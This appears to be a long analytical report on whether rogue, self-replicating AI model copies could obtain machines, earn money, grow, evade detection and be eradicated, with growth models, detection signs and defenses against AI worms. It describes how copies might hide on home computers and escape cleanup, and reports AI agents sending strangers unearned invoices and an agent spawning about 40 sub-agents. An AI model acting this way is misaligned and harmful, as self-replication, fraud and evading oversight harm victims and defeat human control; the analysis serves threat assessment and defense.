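A direct test would run a quantized model on a 24 GB graphics card and give it an isolated set of ordinary Windows PCs as targets, with default security on and no planted flaws. The test should measure the agent's success at breaking in and at installing itself separately, because a better installer could quickly improve installation without helping the agent break in.

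## How would a population of copies get machines, and could it grow?

In those experiments, researchers chose the machines that new copies would run on. Outside a laboratory, a copy would have to break into a computer, rent a GPU, buy hardware, or find someone willing to host it. A smaller model makes each of these easier, but each also has limits unrelated to the model's size.

### Compromised computers

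A copy on a stolen machine doesn't pay for hardware or electricity. Guan and colleagues think this could disrupt the economics of computer security. Until now, an attacker could pay experts to tailor an attack to each target, or release a worm that spread almost for free but stopped working once people patched the few flaws it used. A worm that runs a model on its victims' hardware could tailor its attacks and still spread almost for free.

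A smaller footprint makes more machines worth stealing. Air and colleagues expect the supply of suitable servers to grow as models shrink and more servers get GPUs, and a model that fits on a gaming card adds millions of household computers. Household computers are harder to reach than servers because a home router normally blocks connections from outside. Malware usually gets onto them when somebody opens a file or installs a program, so the copies would usually have to fool people, which takes a different skill from breaking into a server.

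Ordinary defenses also still work. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that defenders could block the Toronto worm's routes by patching, revoking passwords, isolating infected machines and dividing networks into segments. Most home computers install patches automatically, but few households have anyone to do the rest.

### Rented GPUs

Renting is much cheaper for a copy that needs less hardware. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median posted price in November 2026 of $3.92 an hour for an H100 and $0.48 for an RTX 4090 gaming card. At the H100 price, a frontier-size copy on eight to twelve servers, each with eight H100s, would cost $250 to $375 an hour, more than 500 times as much as the gaming card. The difference per agent is smaller, because one large installation can serve many agents at once.

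Supply wouldn't be much of an obstacle for a small population, since the index lists 57% of RTX 4090 offers as available. But the rental company controls the account, the billing and the machine.

### Purchased hardware

Buying a machine is cheaper than renting one if the copy runs for long enough. Renting an RTX 5090 costs $0.72 an hour at Sarı's median price, while running one at full power uses about $0.09 of electricity an hour at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI puts the card's price at $2,500, so it would pay for itself in about five and a half months, or somewhat longer counting the rest of the computer.

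But an agent can't plug in a graphics card. It needs a person to take delivery, put the computer together and connect it, and that person then knows where the copy is and can turn it off.

Agents may be able to hire people for such errands. ITC.ua's *ИИ впервые заплатил человеку* (2026) describes an American who posted evidence that an AI agent had paid him $100 through RentAHuman.ai to hold up a sign saying an AI had paid him to hold it. The site listed more than 24,000 people, who typically asked for $50 to $150 an hour. The evidence came from the man himself and doesn't establish whether a person was directing the agent. The job was also expensive compared with computing, since $100 would rent an RTX 4090 for almost nine days.

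#### Could anyone stop agents from buying GPUs?

In a forum discussion, one participant argued that keeping GPUs away from rogue agents would be nearly impossible. Large numbers of gaming and datacenter cards are spread around the world, and nobody tracks them. Many sellers ask few questions, and an agent with money could recruit people to buy cards for it. Even if the United States and its allies confiscated gaming cards, other countries might have laxer rules.

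Another participant replied that it is hard to stop agents from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop them from paying for compute. More agents would also be easier to detect. Others doubted that access to compute would be easy to block, because it would require controlling who can buy or rent servers with eight H100s. One commenter had rented three of them the previous week without an identity check.

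The reply is more convincing for datacenter servers than for gaming cards. A rental company has a continuing relationship with its customer, so a government could require it to check identities and report suspicious use. A shop sells a gaming card once, usually to someone who wants to play games, and never sees the card again. Payment is therefore much harder to block if the model is small enough to run on a gaming card.

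The argument that agents could easily get GPUs assumes they have money and are roughly as capable as people. A copy small enough to run on a gaming card may lack both the money and the ability. The participant who made the argument also conceded that the world could probably keep rogue agents from getting most GPUs, and claimed only that they might be difficult to shut down completely. This supports the claim that some agents could survive, which is much weaker than the claim that their population could grow large.

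### People who host a copy willingly

Some people would host a copy out of curiosity, for a share of its earnings, or because they sympathized with it. If the model were small, they would only have to leave a gaming computer on. Hundreds of thousands of people have already donated computing time to Folding@home, which simulates proteins for medical research.

A project called Automaton, announced in February 2026, shows that some people want to launch self-supporting agents. According to Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*, each agent starts with a cryptocurrency wallet and must pay for its own servers and processing. If the wallet is empty, the agent stops running. If the agent makes enough profit, it can start a copy and fund it.

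The project's creator, Sigil, has published the code, invited other programmers to improve it, and bought more servers for Conway Cloud, a hosting service linked to the project. Agents that run there depend on a host that can switch them off, so they are less independent than the project's language about sovereign AI suggests. People's enthusiasm for launching such agents isn't evidence that the agents can earn enough to cover their costs.

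If a host gives a copy instructions, the host controls it and the copy isn't rogue. A host who only leaves the computer on can shut down that copy but not the others. With thousands of hosts like that, nobody would control the population as a whole. Its size would depend on how many people wanted to take part, and hosts may quit because they lose interest, want their graphics card for games, or dislike the electricity bill.

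### What a copy costs to run

The table uses Sarı's median rents and an assumed electricity price of $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. At that price, a card that draws 350 watts uses about $0.05 of electricity an hour.

| Where the copy runs | Per hour | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen computer | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Donated or purchased 350-watt card, electricity only | $0.05 | $1.26 | $460 |
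| Rented RTX 4090 (24 GB) | $0.48 | $11.52 | $4,200 |
| Rented RTX 5090 (32 GB) | $0.72 | $17.28 | $6,300 |
| Rented A100 (40 or 80 GB) | $1.94 | $46.56 | $17,000 |

The rest of the computer also uses electricity, perhaps another 100 watts. Rents vary widely between companies, and Air and colleagues gave a range of $1 to $2 an hour for an A100. Renters can often save almost half by paying a "spot" price, which lets the company take the card back at any time. A copy that rented this way would pay less but face a higher removal rate.

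A copy that rents an RTX 4090 therefore needs about $12 a day to keep running, plus whatever it spends on accounts, payment fees and outside services. Many workers in rich countries earn more than $12 an hour.

### Could a small model earn that much?

In September 2026, Bottleneck Labs reported giving seven leading models $300 and a computer each and telling them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). None earned any revenue. Together they spent $359.80 of their money and used $2,833.35 worth of inference, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026). Inference therefore cost at least $5.62 an hour per agent. This is a minimum because the researchers stopped two agents before the 72 hours were up.

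Renting RTX 4090s for the same number of hours would have cost about $240 in total. A small model would have lost much less money, but it would still have needed customers. GPT-5.6 spent $58 on advertising and attracted 48 visitors, one of whom started a $19 order but didn't pay. Muse 1.2 ordered 6,000 fake page views and then did nothing for more than 50 hours.

Two of the agents tried to collect money they hadn't earned. After email providers blocked its advertising, Qwen 3.8 sent 50 strangers invoices totaling $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. Grok 4.5 did the same on a smaller scale. Bottleneck Labs canceled the invoices immediately, so we don't know whether anyone would have paid. Agents this bad at business might make more money from fraud than from honest work, but fraud also leads to complaints and closed accounts.

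Three days is a short time to start a business, and many people would also have earned nothing. In an earlier test, described in Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the model took over a working iPhone app for 24 hours. The number of users rose from 61 to 66, but the app earned no new revenue, and the agent's balance fell from $350 to $250.50.

In that run, the agent made 1,129 tool calls and its model processed 320.7 million input tokens. If the agent called the model about once per tool call, each call included roughly 284,000 input tokens, more than five times as many as fit on an RTX 5090 alongside a typical 32-billion-parameter model. A copy on a gaming card would have to attempt the same work with a much shorter record of what it had done.

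#### Freelance work

Freelancing looks more promising because the customer has already decided to pay for something. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, data analysis and video animation. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000. That averages about $600 per project and $24 an hour.

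Human evaluators count a project as automated if the agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the best automation rate at the index's launch as 2.5%. Eight months later, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. These are all large hosted models. If models on gaming cards trail them by about a year at this kind of work, which may be optimistic, they would now be somewhere around 2.5%.

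Even a 2.5% success rate might be enough to pay the rent, since one $600 project covers an RTX 4090 for 52 days. But the agent would fail 39 of every 40 projects, so it would have to find 40 clients in those 52 days. Freelance sites let clients leave reviews, and an agent with that record would soon stop getting work. It might do better by taking only jobs it does well, if it could tell which those were.

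#### Two small successes

Qu and colleagues cite an agent that reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That comes to $1.19 an hour, enough to rent either gaming card but not an A100.

OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다* describes a smaller success. A developer told several models that their owner had died. He claims that one of them, Gemini 4 Neon, opened a cryptocurrency wallet, started about 40 subordinate agents and won about $5 in online contests in 30 hours. That is about $0.17 an hour, which is more than the electricity for a gaming card costs but less than renting one. Nobody has verified the claim, and the model was hosted, with someone else paying for its inference.

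In the blog example, the population could double every week if each agent kept earning the same amount. An agent that earned $200 a week and paid $81 in rent would have $119 left, enough to start another copy and pay its first week's rent. But a thousand such agents would publish two million posts a week and compete for the same readers.

People could also run the same agents and keep the profits. A commenter on Segerie's essay argued that companies will do this before rogue agents appear, and that competition will push the price of AI work down to the cost of the computing it uses. A rogue agent that rents its hardware would then have no profit to spend on growth, and would probably lose money, because customers have good reasons to prefer a seller they can identify.

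As of late 2026, there is little evidence that a small model could reliably earn enough to rent a machine, though the amount it would need is low enough that modest improvements could matter. Covering the electricity on a donated machine would be much easier. A copy on a stolen machine doesn't need to earn anything, so its growth depends on how quickly it can find other machines.

### The growth condition, with an example

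A population grows only if its daily birth rate *b* exceeds its daily removal rate *d*. For copies that spread by breaking into machines, the birth rate is

*b* = machines probed per day × share that are exploitable × share of those able to run the model × chance of a successful installation

The following example uses invented numbers, except for a 69% chance of successful installation, which comes from the Toronto worm's test on real GPUs. Each copy probes 20 machines a day, 0.1% of them are exploitable, and 5% of the exploitable ones can run the model.

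A copy then finds an exploitable machine once every 50 days and one that can also run the model once every 1,000 days. Allowing for failed installations, it produces a new copy about once every four years, so *b* is 0.00069. Suppose half of the copies are gone after ten days, the median time Air and colleagues quote for companies to detect an intrusion. About 7% of copies then disappear each day, so *d* is about 0.07. A population of 1,000 would fall to fewer than 120 within a month.

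Dividing *b* by *d* gives the average number of new copies each copy produces before it is lost. The population grows if this number is above one.

| Machines probed per day | Exploitable | Able to run the model | *b* | New copies per copy (*b* ÷ *d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 5% | 0.00069 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.0069 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 100% | 0.014 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 1% | 50% | 0.069 | 1 |
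| 5,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 0.17 | 2.5 |

In the second row, *b* is ten times too low even though half of the exploitable machines can run the model. In the last row, only 5% of exploitable machines are suitable, but the copies probe 250 times as many machines and the population doubles about once a week.

A copy that probes 20 machines a day has over an hour to study each one. At 5,000 a day, it has 17 seconds for each. Even an RTX 5090 running a 27-billion-parameter model could generate at most about 2,300 tokens in that time, so a simple program would have to do most of the probing and leave only the promising machines to the model. Worms have scanned networks without AI for decades. Rapid scanning is also easy to notice, so *d* would probably rise along with *b*.

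A population that tends to grow can still die out early, because a single founding copy might be lost before it reproduces. If each copy produces 2.5 others on average and losses are independent, a population that starts with one copy has about a 41% chance of dying out, compared with about one in 8,000 for one that starts with ten.

### Which inputs hardware changes

Better consumer hardware and smaller models mainly increase the share of machines that can run the model. Based on the Steam survey's figures, about 30 times as many gaming machines could run an 8-billion-parameter model as could run a 33-billion-parameter one.

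But this share can't exceed 100%. In the third row of the table, every machine can run the model, and each copy still produces only 0.2 others. With those numbers, better hardware alone could not make the population grow.

Hardware affects the other inputs less directly. A faster card would let a copy examine more machines in a day, and a standard installer would probably raise the 69%. The share of exploitable machines depends on their software, their owners and the skill of the model. A smaller model could probably exploit fewer of them, which would cancel some of the gain from having more machines to run on. If switching to an 8-billion-parameter model made 30 times as many machines suitable but cut the exploitable share to a thirtieth, *b* would stay the same.

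The effect on *d* could go either way, depending partly on how quickly owners notice a copy.

### Why growth slows

Even if the birth rate *b* starts well above *d*, it falls as the population grows, because more of the suitable machines already have a copy. If copies occupy a share *f* of those machines, only 1 − *f* of the targets they find are free, and the birth rate falls from *b* to *b* × (1 − *f*). In the last row of the table, growth stops when 0.17 × (1 − *f*) equals 0.07, which happens when copies occupy about 59% of the suitable machines.

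The number of suitable machines could be small. Suppose the copies can reach a billion computers. If 0.1% are exploitable and 5% of those can run the model, there are 50,000 suitable machines and the population levels off at about 30,000 copies. This assumes that another copy can take over a machine as soon as its owner removes the previous one. If owners also fix the flaw, the number of available machines shrinks and the population eventually declines.

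New flaws can replenish the supply of vulnerable machines. Guan and colleagues warn that a worm able to use flaws within days of their publication could spread before many organizations had patched them. They point out that the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017, even though a patch for the flaw it used had been available for months.

Their own worm spread more slowly than exponentially from the start. The number of infected machines rose roughly in a straight line, then leveled off as the worm ran short of machines and the difficult ones remained. Linear growth means *b* was falling even while many targets were left. One likely reason is that all the copies in a run shared a fixed amount of GPU time, so each new copy left less for the others. Copies with their own GPUs wouldn't have this problem, but a network made up mostly of machines without GPUs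 would.

### Botnets and covert mining networks

Criminals have already built large networks of hijacked machines, which provide a rough check on these numbers. The Mirai botnet, mostly internet-connected cameras and home routers, peaked at about 600,000 devices in 2016. Smominru, which secretly mined cryptocurrency, had infected more than 500,000 Windows machines by early 2018. A successful malware network can therefore realistically reach hundreds of thousands of machines.

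Far fewer of those machines could have hosted a copy. None of Mirai's cameras and routers could run a useful language model. If 5% of Smominru's machines could have run one, the botnet would have had room for about 26,000 copies. The true share was probably much lower, because most of its machines seem to have been servers, and few servers have a large graphics card.

These networks had advantages that a rogue AI population would lack. Their programs were small enough to install in seconds, whereas a copy has to bring or download many gigabytes of weights. The networks also had human operators who could add new exploits and repair what broke. An AI population would have to do that work itself, and how well it did would depend on the ability of a model small enough to fit on its victims' machines.

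Covert mining is the closer comparison because, like a language model, it keeps a machine busy for long periods. It also makes money without having to find customers, but each machine earns very little. The Smominru botnet brought in about $8,500 a day in early 2018, or less than two cents per machine. At that rate, a population would need the earnings of about 700 stolen computers to rent one RTX 4090.

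## Would the machines it runs on be found and cleaned?

The growth example assumed that a population loses about 7% of its copies each day, a rate based on how long companies take to detect intruders. Households have no security staff, so copies might last longer on home computers. But a language model is much more conspicuous than ordinary malware, and the computer's owner may be sitting next to it.

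### Signs of a running model

A 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 15 GB at 4 bits per parameter, thousands of times more than ordinary malware, which is usually a few megabytes or less. The model takes about 20 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second and then stays on the disk.

To run at a useful speed, the model also has to be in the graphics card's memory. On a 24 GB card, this leaves less than 9 GB for the copy's context and everything else that uses the card. Many recent games need 8 GB or more, so a game would probably stutter or fail to start.

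The card also draws a lot of power while the model generates text. An RTX 5090 at full power uses about 14 kilowatt-hours a day, nearly half as much as an average American home. That adds about $60 a month to the electricity bill at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, and the heat and fan noise are easy to notice in a small room. A real copy would use less, because an agent spends part of its time waiting for web pages and other programs.

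Network traffic is a weaker sign. The model's own text never leaves the machine, so most traffic comes from what the agent does, such as visiting websites or probing other computers. Making a new copy is easier to notice because it can mean uploading 15 GB. On a slow home connection this takes hours and may keep freezing other people's video calls in the house.

| Sign | Copy running a 27-billion-parameter model | Ordinary malware | Innocent cause on a gaming computer |
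|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming data | About 15 GB | A few megabytes or less | Downloading a game |
| Graphics memory | 15 GB or more while the model is loaded | Little or none | Playing a game |
| Load, heat and power | High while the model is working | Low, except for covert mining | Playing a game |
| Outgoing data | Up to 15 GB for each new copy | Usually small | Backing up files |

A gaming computer can show all of these signs without any intruder. It would be odd, though, for the graphics card's memory to stay full after the game has closed, or for the card to run hot at night when nobody is using the machine. The signs are strongest when the copy is doing the most work. An idle copy uses little power, but it earns no money and makes no new copies.

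### Who is watching?

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which records the programs running on each computer and alerts security staff to unusual ones. A language model on an accountant's computer should stand out. But companies still miss a lot, including two of the 2026 break-ins by Claude models.

Air and colleagues give a median detection time of 10 days for companies, from the 2024 edition of *M-Trends*, an annual report by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The newest edition, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), gives 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. If half of all copies disappeared within 14 days, the removal rate would be about 4.8% a day, compared with 6.7% at 10 days.

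This median is a poor guide to how long a copy would last. It covers only intrusions that somebody eventually noticed and that were serious enough for Mandiant to investigate. It also includes ransomware attacks, which victims discover as soon as the attackers lock their files. A rogue copy wouldn't reveal itself that way, so espionage is a closer comparison. Kutscher reports a median of 122 days for espionage, or about a 0.6% chance of discovery each day. But a rogue copy might be easier to notice than a spy because it would run the graphics card at full power, which spies don't normally do.

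Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days to intruders who settle on edge devices, such as routers, where companies usually have no endpoint software. According to Kutscher's summary, one malicious program has stayed on such devices for nearly 400 days. Intruders last longest on these devices, but a copy that needs to run its own model can't use them because they have little storage and no graphics card.

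A cloud provider can observe a rented machine from outside, but high GPU load is almost useless as a warning because ordinary customers also keep their GPUs busy. Complaints from other companies and unpaid bills are more useful signs. If the copy has broken into a machine that someone else is renting, that customer may notice first, because their work slows down.

The main automatic defense at home is antivirus software, which Windows includes and turns on by default. Microsoft also distributes a tool that removes common malware through Windows updates. An internet provider can warn a customer whose computer is attacking others, or cut off the connection. But nobody at home investigates an unexplained process the way a company's security staff would. In Kutscher's data, even companies found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in only 52% of cases.

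The other defense is the machine's owner, who can remove a rogue AI without knowing what one is. Someone whose new game won't run has a strong reason to find out why, and reinstalling Windows or replacing the disk usually removes the AI. But the owner may blame the game instead, or put up with a slow computer for months.

Owners also switch their computers off. This doesn't remove a copy that restarts with the machine, but a computer that is on for four hours a day gives the copy only a sixth of the working time it would have in a datacenter. If uploading the weights takes three of those hours, little time is left for finding a new machine. Switching computers off can therefore lower the birth rate even if nobody discovers the copy.

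### Four reasons detection might be hard

Air and colleagues accept that self-replication leaves visible signs but give four reasons why defenders might miss them. They were considering servers, and the four reasons do not apply equally well to household computers.

In the experiments, the agents moved the weights in several different ways, so a defender who looks for one transfer method will miss others. On a home network, the amount of data matters more than the method. Large downloads are common on gaming computers, so an incoming model could easily pass for a game. An outgoing model would be more unusual, since few households send 15 GB to a computer they have no connection with. The internet provider could see the volume, though it might mistake the transfer for an online backup.

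The agents also set up each copy differently, with different folders, startup scripts and settings. Antivirus software relies partly on known patterns, so a security company that learned to recognize one installation might not recognize the next. The copies differ because the agents improvise each installation. A standard installer, like the one in the Toronto worm, would make copying more reliable but would also make the copies look more alike.

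Air and colleagues' third reason is that moving large models and running them on GPUs is routine where people do machine learning. Few households do this, so it should be easier to recognize as unusual there. But some do, which makes it hard for a security company to act on this sign alone. Suppose 4 million home computers have a 24 GB card and 5% of their owners run language models. That is 200,000 legitimate models. If there were also 1,000 rogue copies and every running model triggered an alert, 99.5% of the alerts would be false alarms.

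An owner can usually tell at once whether a language model running on their machine is one they installed. A message telling the owner that a program is running a language model and asking whether they installed it would annoy a few hobbyists but give everyone else a useful warning. It would fail if the owner dismissed it or if someone else in the household had installed the model.

The last reason is that new copies could appear faster than people could remove them. A copy took 30 to 60 minutes to replicate in the experiments, while companies take days to detect an intrusion. At one copy an hour, a single agent would make 336 copies in 14 days. But the experimenters had supplied the targets. If finding suitable machines is the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, as Air and colleagues suspect, the time needed to copy the files hardly matters. Their comparison also assumes that people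 respond to each incident by hand, whereas antivirus software can remove a program it recognizes from thousands of machines on the same day.

### Countermeasures from the Toronto experiment

Guan and colleagues' worm took five days to reach half of its network because it made hundreds of calls to its model for each target. Older worms, which replay a fixed attack, can spread in minutes. Guan and colleagues say the slower pace gives defenders more time to respond, but they expect this advantage to shrink as hardware and models improve.

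Guan and colleagues recommend three kinds of defense. One is to watch for the worm's behavior. In the experiment, it contacted its other instances through unusual network ports, added its own login keys to machines it had taken over, and used the same stolen passwords on one machine after another. Monitoring software could look for all of these. But the researchers deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide, so they warn that a worm built by criminals might be harder to spot.

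Defenders can also fix flaws before a worm reaches them. They can use the same kind of model as the worm to search their own systems, then test and install patches automatically. They have roughly as long as the worm takes to arrive. This works only if a patch exists, and Kutscher estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting a flaw, on average, a week before its patch came out. A copy limited to a small model would more likely depend on older, published flaws, and installing patches promptly does work against those.

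The third is to limit where a worm can go from one infected machine. Companies can divide a network into small segments and check that every request for access is authorized, even if it comes from inside. Every machine in the Toronto network could reach every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. Removing unneeded software also leaves fewer flaws to exploit.

Most of this advice is for organizations. Home networks are usually undivided too, but dividing one would protect little because it contains only a few computers, and often only one with a good graphics card. The parts useful to a household are automatic updates and a router that refuses incoming connections by default. Many homes already have both, but the Toronto experiment did not test either.

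### How long earlier infections lasted

#### Covert mining

If owners quickly noticed slow, hot computers and cleaned them, covert mining networks should have trouble surviving.

The Smominru botnet was still spreading more than two years after it first appeared. Security Affairs reports that it infected 90,000 machines in August 2019, at a rate of 4,700 a day. If the 90,000 were all the machines in the network that month and 4,700 was a typical day, each machine stayed infected for very roughly 19 days at most, on average (90,000 / 4,700). The true average could be longer if the network also included many machines infected earlier.

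Harpaz (2019), in *The Massive Propagation Of The Smominru Botnet*, found that many machines were reinfected after someone had removed the malware. According to SecurityWeek, this happened to a quarter of the victims, apparently because they had cleaned the machine without fixing the weakness that let the malware in.

Most of Smominru's victims were small servers with one to four processor cores. A miner may run for months on a server kept in a cupboard, where nobody hears the fan. The owner of a gaming computer would probably notice one sooner.

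#### Conficker

The best evidence on how slowly people clean home computers comes from Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008. Microsoft had already published a patch for the flaw it exploited. Each day, infected machines tried to contact a new list of internet addresses for instructions. A group of companies and researchers worked out the lists in advance and took control of the addresses. This cut the worm off from its creators and let the group record which machines were still infected.

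*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used almost six years of these records to measure the cleanup in 62 countries. Infections kept rising until about the end of 2010, well after the worm had lost its operators, because it could still spread by itself. They then fell steadily, by 37% a year in the median country. The rate ranged from about 23% a year in the slowest countries to more than 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected at the end of the period.

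The number of machines infected with Conficker fell by 37% a year, or about 0.13% a day, which halves it in 18 months. Companies in Mandiant's data detect half of their intrusions within two weeks. The comparison is rough because the Conficker figure is a net decline. Some machines were reinfected, so people were cleaning them somewhat faster than 37% a year.

In most countries, the large majority of machines infected with Conficker were on ordinary home internet providers' networks. Several governments and industry groups had set up centers to help these customers, typically by having providers notify them and by offering free removal tools. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that countries with such centers cleaned up faster. They suggest that some providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer did anything.

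The Netherlands may be a partial exception. Its two largest providers ran their own cleanup programs, and the share of Dutch infections on home providers' networks fell from 72% in 2010 to 37% in 2013. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that providers can reduce infections by acting on the warnings.

A language model would probably not last as long as Conficker did. The worm placed little burden on most machines, so owners had no reason to look for it, whereas a model would take over their graphics card. Conficker also lasted longest on neglected computers. Asghari and colleagues found that infections disappeared even more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP, the old operating system that many of the infections depended on. A computer with a 24 GB card is usually new, expensive and in regular use. But today's gaming computers will eventually be neglected too, and by then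 they may be able to run better models than they can now.

In another way, Conficker could understate the problem, because Microsoft and much of the security industry worked together against it and knew exactly what to look for.

#### Mozi

Mozi is closer to a rogue population in that it has kept reproducing with nobody in charge. It is a botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices that appeared in 2019. Each infected device looks for others to infect and sends them the program directly, so the botnet doesn't need a central server. In late 2023, someone, possibly Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities, sent a command through the network that replaced the malware with a harmless program. Many people regarded this as the end of Mozi.

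Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen (*MoZombie*) monitored the Mozi network for ten months in 2025 and still found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day. Earlier studies had counted 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022. The methods differ, so the comparison is approximate, but the takedown clearly did not eliminate Mozi. Its operators seem to be gone, since the researchers saw no new instructions or versions, and the newest flaw the malware exploits dates from 2022.

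Half of Mozi's infections lasted less than about 10 hours, and the average was 49 hours, so it must have gained several thousand new infections every day to keep its size. Some of these were probably repeat infections, because a device receives a new identifier each time it is reinfected. In September 2025 the number of infected devices on one Pakistani provider's network jumped from 4 to 1,014, perhaps because people had connected old equipment with a known flaw.

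Mozi shows that a population can survive for a long time despite a very high removal rate, as long as new infections are just as frequent. This would be much harder for a language model. Mozi's program is tiny and runs on cheap devices that people rarely update. If copies of a language model lasted two days on average, each would have to find a suitable computer, break into it and deliver 15 GB about once every two days just to keep the population from shrinking.

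Devices infected with Mozi keep lists of one another, and 83 long-lived devices appear in the lists of 71% of the others. Mohammed and colleagues think that removing such devices could seriously disrupt the network. The same approach might work against a worm whose copies share a few GPU machines, but it would do little against copies that each run their own model and don't need to communicate.

### Cutting a population down and eradicating it

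Defenders usually go after a botnet's control servers, because seizing a few servers is easier than cleaning hundreds of thousands of computers. This can make the botnet useless to its owners, which is often the main goal. Conficker's infected machines, for example, did little harm after they lost contact with its operators. A rogue AI population has no owner to cut off, so defenders could stop the copies from acting only by cleaning the machines or disabling the harness on all of them.

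Cleaning can shrink a population quickly without coming close to eradicating it, because some machines are much harder to reach than others. Suppose a population has 10,000 copies and makes no new ones. Of these, 9,000 are on well-watched machines, where half of the remaining copies disappear every two weeks, and 1,000 are on neglected ones, where the number falls by 37% a year, as it did with Conficker. After three months, about 1,000 copies are left. After a year there are still 630, nearly all on neglected machines. At that rate, the population would take another 14 years to fall to one copy.

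A 90% reduction in three months is a success for most purposes. It greatly limits what the copies can do together. The remaining copies will eventually die out unless they can reproduce, in which case the population may recover once defenders turn to something else. Emotet returned within a year of its takedown, though in that case people rebuilt it.

Reinfection makes it easier for a rogue population to recover after its machines are cleaned. A computer that has been cleaned but not patched can be infected again by the next copy that finds it, as happened to a quarter of Smominru's victims. Infected machines are also more likely than others to have a second infection. Asghari and colleagues found that 15% of the internet addresses with GameoverZeus, a later and more dangerous botnet than Conficker, also had Conficker. A stricter, day-by-day comparison gave 6%. Both figures are far higher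 than chance would produce, since each infection affected only a small share of internet users.

Cleaning only one kind of machine may not be enough either. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives an example with two classes of system, neither of which could sustain an infection without the other. Suppose each copy on a home computer produces 0.5 new copies on home computers and 0.6 on office computers, and each copy on an office computer does the same. The population would shrink if it were confined to either class, but across both, each copy produces 1.1 others and the population grows. In the paper's example, the combined number is 1.092, and it falls to 0.381 once defenders isolate the systems from outside contact and prevent the infection from surviving a cleanup. Blocking the routes between classes can therefore help a lot even if defenders can't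 clean every machine.

The weights would remain in circulation whatever happened to the copies. Some agents in the Palisade experiments downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, and removing a model from public sites would hinder copies that do this. But most of the successful agents took the weights from the machine they were already on. Antivirus companies can't delete the weights wherever they find them, because hobbyists and businesses use the same files, so the companies would have to identify the harness or its behavior instead.

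Defenders might also be unable to tell whether they had removed every copy. Researchers can count Conficker infections because each infected machine contacts an address that defenders control, and they can count Mozi infections because the devices answer requests for their lists of neighbors. A copy that runs its own model doesn't have to do either. If the last few hundred copies were on home computers, with no security staff and no common server, they might go unnoticed until they began to spread again.

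## If such a population survived, how much could it do?

A few hundred unnoticed copies on home computers would be viable in the weakest sense, because they would persist. How much they could do depends partly on whether they must work as separate small models or can pool their machines to run a large one.

### Can home computers replace a datacenter?

A model that is too large for one machine can run on several. A language model passes each token through a sequence of layers, so each machine can hold some of the layers. In this arrangement, called pipeline inference, the first machine runs the first few layers and sends the result, a list of numbers, to the machine with the next layers. The last machine produces the new token and sends it back to the first, which starts processing it to produce the next token.

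The frontier-size model in the earlier estimate takes up 5 TB, which would fill about 208 graphics cards with 24 GB each and leave no room for context. If each hop between homes takes 30 milliseconds, one token would take 208 × 0.03, or about 6.2 seconds, and a 1,000-token reply would take an hour and 44 minutes. The 100,000-token job that an RTX 5090 could do in 13 minutes with a 27-billion-parameter model would take about a week. A small model on the first machine could speed this up by predicting several tokens for the large one to check in a single pass, but probably only by a factor of two or three.

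The pipeline can work on many replies at once, since each machine is free once it has passed a token on. Upload speed then becomes the limit. If the numbers for one token take 32 kB, a home connection that uploads 20 megabits (2.5 MB) per second can pass on at most 78 tokens per second. That would be enough to give about 490 agents one token each every 6.2 seconds. If the same 208 cards were RTX 4090s running separate copies of the 27-billion-parameter model, they could generate up to 15,500 tokens per second, about 200 times as many. Text that the agents read also has to go through the pipeline, so a 30,000-token document would occupy it for more than six minutes.

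Home computers are also unreliable. If each machine is online 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 208 are online together 0.95^208 of the time, or about 12 minutes a year. Keeping each slice of the model on two machines raises this to 59% of the time, and keeping it on three raises it to 97% but requires 624 machines. But few gaming computers are on 95% of the time. If they were on for four hours a day at random times, the population would need about 49 machines per slice, or 10,000 in all, to reach 97%. It would also have to replace every machine that an owner cleaned, and uploading the 24 GB slice to the new machine would take almost three hours.

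Datacenter links are much better for this. A participant in the forum discussion that produced the 5 TB estimate did a similar calculation for 20 servers, each with eight H100s, joined by links of 1 GB per second. The model had 10 trillion parameters and used a quarter of them for each token. The links could carry about 30,000 tokens per second. At half that rate, each server would perform 3.75 quadrillion operations per second, or 20 to 25% of its capacity. The participant thought this was borderline but would probably work. By the same arithmetic, the cards in the home pipeline would be busy only about 1% of the time.

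A population with access to datacenter servers could therefore run a frontier-size model across several sites, but a population confined to home computers realistically could not. Running such a model would also require its weights, which the developers of the largest hosted models don't publish.

#### Smaller pipelines

Pooling works better for medium-sized models. The table uses 4 bits per parameter, 24 GB cards, 30 milliseconds per hop and 95% availability, and again leaves out the memory needed for context.

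| Parameters | Cards | Time per token | Time for 1,000 tokens | All machines online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 billion | 3 | 0.09 seconds | 1.5 minutes | 86% of the time |
| 500 billion | 11 | 0.33 seconds | 5.5 minutes | 57% |
| 1.8 trillion | 38 | 1.1 seconds | 19 minutes | 14% |
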